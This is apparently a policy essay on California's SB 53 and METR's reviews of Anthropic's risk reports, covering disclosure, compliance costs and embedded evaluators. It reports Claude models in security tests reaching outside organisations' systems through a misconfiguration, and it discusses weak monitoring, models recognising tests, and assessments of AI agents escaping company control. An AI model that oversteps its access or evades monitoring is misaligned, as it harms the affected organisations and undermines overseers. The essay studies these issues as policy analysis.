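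Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests. The scan found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

The scan missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident from January 2026, the first month SB 53 was in force. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious.

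If the January incident had qualified under SB 53, Anthropic would have had 15 days to report it after discovering it in August. No law required Anthropic to search so widely, and it published the result, so in this case the prospect of having more to disclose did not stop a company from looking. But Anthropic had already publicly disclosed three similar incidents, which made a fourth less damaging to admit.

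### What METR could see that the public could not

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's review of the August report, based only on Anthropic's internal version. It tests how much a careful reader can learn from a developer's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

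Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

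Readers of the public version of Anthropic's report can follow much of its reasoning. It sets out eight numbered claims, each with a stated degree of confidence. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". The case would weaken if the first claim stopped being true. The report also lists its own limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

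The public version was a worse guide to monitoring, one of the kinds of safety work most at risk of being crowded out. It has a long appendix on how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Customers or investors who read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring.

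METR had much more access for its next two reviews, which it published on November 5. It spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

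The other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how quickly that research was accelerating. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

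| | October review | November reviews |
|---|---|---|
| What METR studied | The internal risk report | The internal report, other private data and staff interviews |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto or redact | Redact non-public information |
| What it redacted | Nothing | Most of the key evidence on acceleration |
| What readers learned | METR's reasoning and its doubts about monitoring | METR's conclusions, but only part of the basis for them |

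More access gave METR a better view of the company but left the public more dependent on METR's judgement. SB 53's quarterly summaries involve a similar trade-off, because only the state sees them.

### Small firms and scarce experts

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and other critics of AI regulation argue that compliance costs fall hardest on startups, which can't spread the cost of lawyers and policy staff over a large business. The arithmetic partly supports them. If compliance takes ten people who cost $500,000 each, the $5 million bill is 1% of revenue for a company that has just passed SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 0.01% for one with $50 billion.

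Few startups come near the law's thresholds, however. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a developer would need about 69 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. A company that can pay for such a training run can probably also afford to file incident reports. Newer chips lower the cost, so smaller firms will gradually come under the law if the threshold stays where it is. Those with less than $500 million in revenue don't have to publish a framework or send the state regular risk summaries, but they still have to publish a report with each new model and report incidents.

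Some support for disclosure comes from people who usually oppose heavy regulation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

The argument about experts is stronger, since companies can't quickly train more of them. Several organisations also want the same people. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, had 13 writers. One has since joined Anthropic, one has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and two have moved to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. One of the study's advisers is now at OpenAI. These are mostly policy specialists, but an evaluator who can judge a frontier model's alignment is probably at least as hard to find.

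Still, nobody has shown that SB 53 took such people away from other safety work. The strongest evidence that it did is Karnofsky's warning, but that concerned a voluntary policy that required far more of Anthropic than the California law does. If the law has diverted experts, it more likely did so at companies that had to build a reporting process from scratch.

#### What the companies ask for

Large developers do not always treat regulation as an unwanted burden. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. But Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill that would override significant parts of state law, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which describes the draft as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others.

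At the end of September, leaders of the largest AI companies also signed a voluntary statement of principles with President Trump that promised "robust internal controls", according to CBS News. Companies may prefer one federal law or a voluntary promise because either costs less than complying with several state regimes. They may also prefer less binding rules. Their public support for disclosure is therefore weak evidence that disclosure is inexpensive or effective.

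### Does documentation pay for itself?

Supporters of documentation argue almost the opposite of a16z. They say a team that writes down its evidence will notice gaps, avoid repeating old tests and answer the next reviewer more quickly, which makes models safer and eventually saves money.

Anthropic's fourth incident is a good example of the first benefit. Its staff found the missing transcripts because they were preparing evidence for an outsider, and the discovery led to a much larger search. In terms of the multitask model, reporting and monitoring were complements.

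Reviews have also prompted corrections. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. METR then updated its review to reflect changes that Anthropic planned to make to the public version. A developer that has to defend its reasoning may find that it needs more tests, although a better-supported report does not in itself make a model safer.

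All these examples come from one company, which invited the scrutiny. There is no comparable evidence that documentation lowers costs. Anthropic's own reports now cover more risks than the pilot did, so any time it saved on old questions may have gone into new ones.

### Evidence for later rules

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state commissioned before it passed SB 53, recommended that government trust developers to manage risks but verify their claims. The Carnegie study by Ziosi and twelve co-writers builds on this, arguing that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. A disclosure law lets them collect evidence in the meantime, even if it does little to improve safety in its first years.

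This is probably the best argument for the current laws, because it doesn't depend on customers reading safety reports. It also means a small amount of crowding out could be worth accepting in return for better rules later.

So far, though, the evidence that has influenced policy does not appear to have come from SB 53's filings. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's disclosure and of Anthropic's weak monitoring from METR. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents and signed two bills to strengthen safeguards. Officials may have learned more from confidential reports, but outsiders can't check. The first annual summary in January could show whether those reports contain anything that companies had not already published.

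The Carnegie study accepts that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Comparing voluntary disclosures also takes a lot of work. For a progress report in May, Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to find out what 13 companies publish about the effects of their models, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

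### Compliance on paper

Critics such as Americans for Responsible Innovation have a different worry about disclosure, that without verification a company can comply and change nothing. Anthropic's two frameworks give this objection some support. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, says its Frontier Compliance Framework is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

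SB 53 may have encouraged this split. The state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to put cautious promises in the legal document and ambitious ones elsewhere. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi. A company that learns something new about its models may need to change its methods quickly. Anthropic, for example, revised its threshold for automated AI research between its February and August reports. But an auditor who checked only the legal framework would test the company against its least demanding promises.

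The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is also less strict in one respect, because it dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control. Anthropic made the change voluntarily, and nothing suggests that SB 53 caused it.

However, the August report seems to be more than empty compliance. In it, Anthropic admits, for example, that unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources and that the company trained on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Anthropic could have left out much of this and still satisfied the law.

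In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October 2026. Robinson argued that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that the solution had to go deeper than specific rules or new laws, to the companies' culture. He did not say that writing reports had displaced other safety work. His complaint is closer to Haddon-Cave's about the Nimrod, that an organisation can produce a document without acting on it.

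### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them, although it could have vetoed METR's review of its misalignment case that same month.

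Evaluators who are always present should be harder to game than inspectors whose visits a company can prepare for. Nursing homes, for example, prepared for inspections by adding staff hours. Embedded evaluators can also look at the examples a company leaves out of its public report. METR found signs of weak monitoring in such examples.

Illinois's audits will check whether a developer followed its own framework, which is narrower than METR's review of whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. A developer could pass such an audit with tests that would not detect a dangerous model.

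Both kinds of review take up the time of people who understand the models. Anthropic supplied several drafts and extra evidence for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). If each answer took one researcher a day, answering the questions would have taken about five working weeks.

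If each of the six embedded evaluators needed five hours of staff time a week, the total would be 30 hours, which is less than one full-time job and little for a large company. But if all the questions went to a monitoring team of ten, they would take up 7.5% of its time. Access to internal records should reduce the load, since evaluators can look things up themselves. The load would grow if an Illinois auditor, European officials and METR all asked for the same evidence in different forms.

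Outside evaluators could also reduce a developer's own safety effort by reassuring its staff. For example, a safety team that knows METR is checking its monitoring might check it less carefully. So far, the opposite seems to have happened at Anthropic, where preparing material for METR led staff to investigate further.

METR depends partly on the companies it assesses. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, some of which it uses for its own research, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. A company that disliked METR's findings could decline to invite it back. Illinois's auditors will instead depend on developers to hire and pay them.

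Participation has so far been wider than any state law requires. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all joined the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would escape their control. But a voluntary arrangement also depends on employees feeling free to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information, according to the Associated Press. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, which evaluators need to hear.
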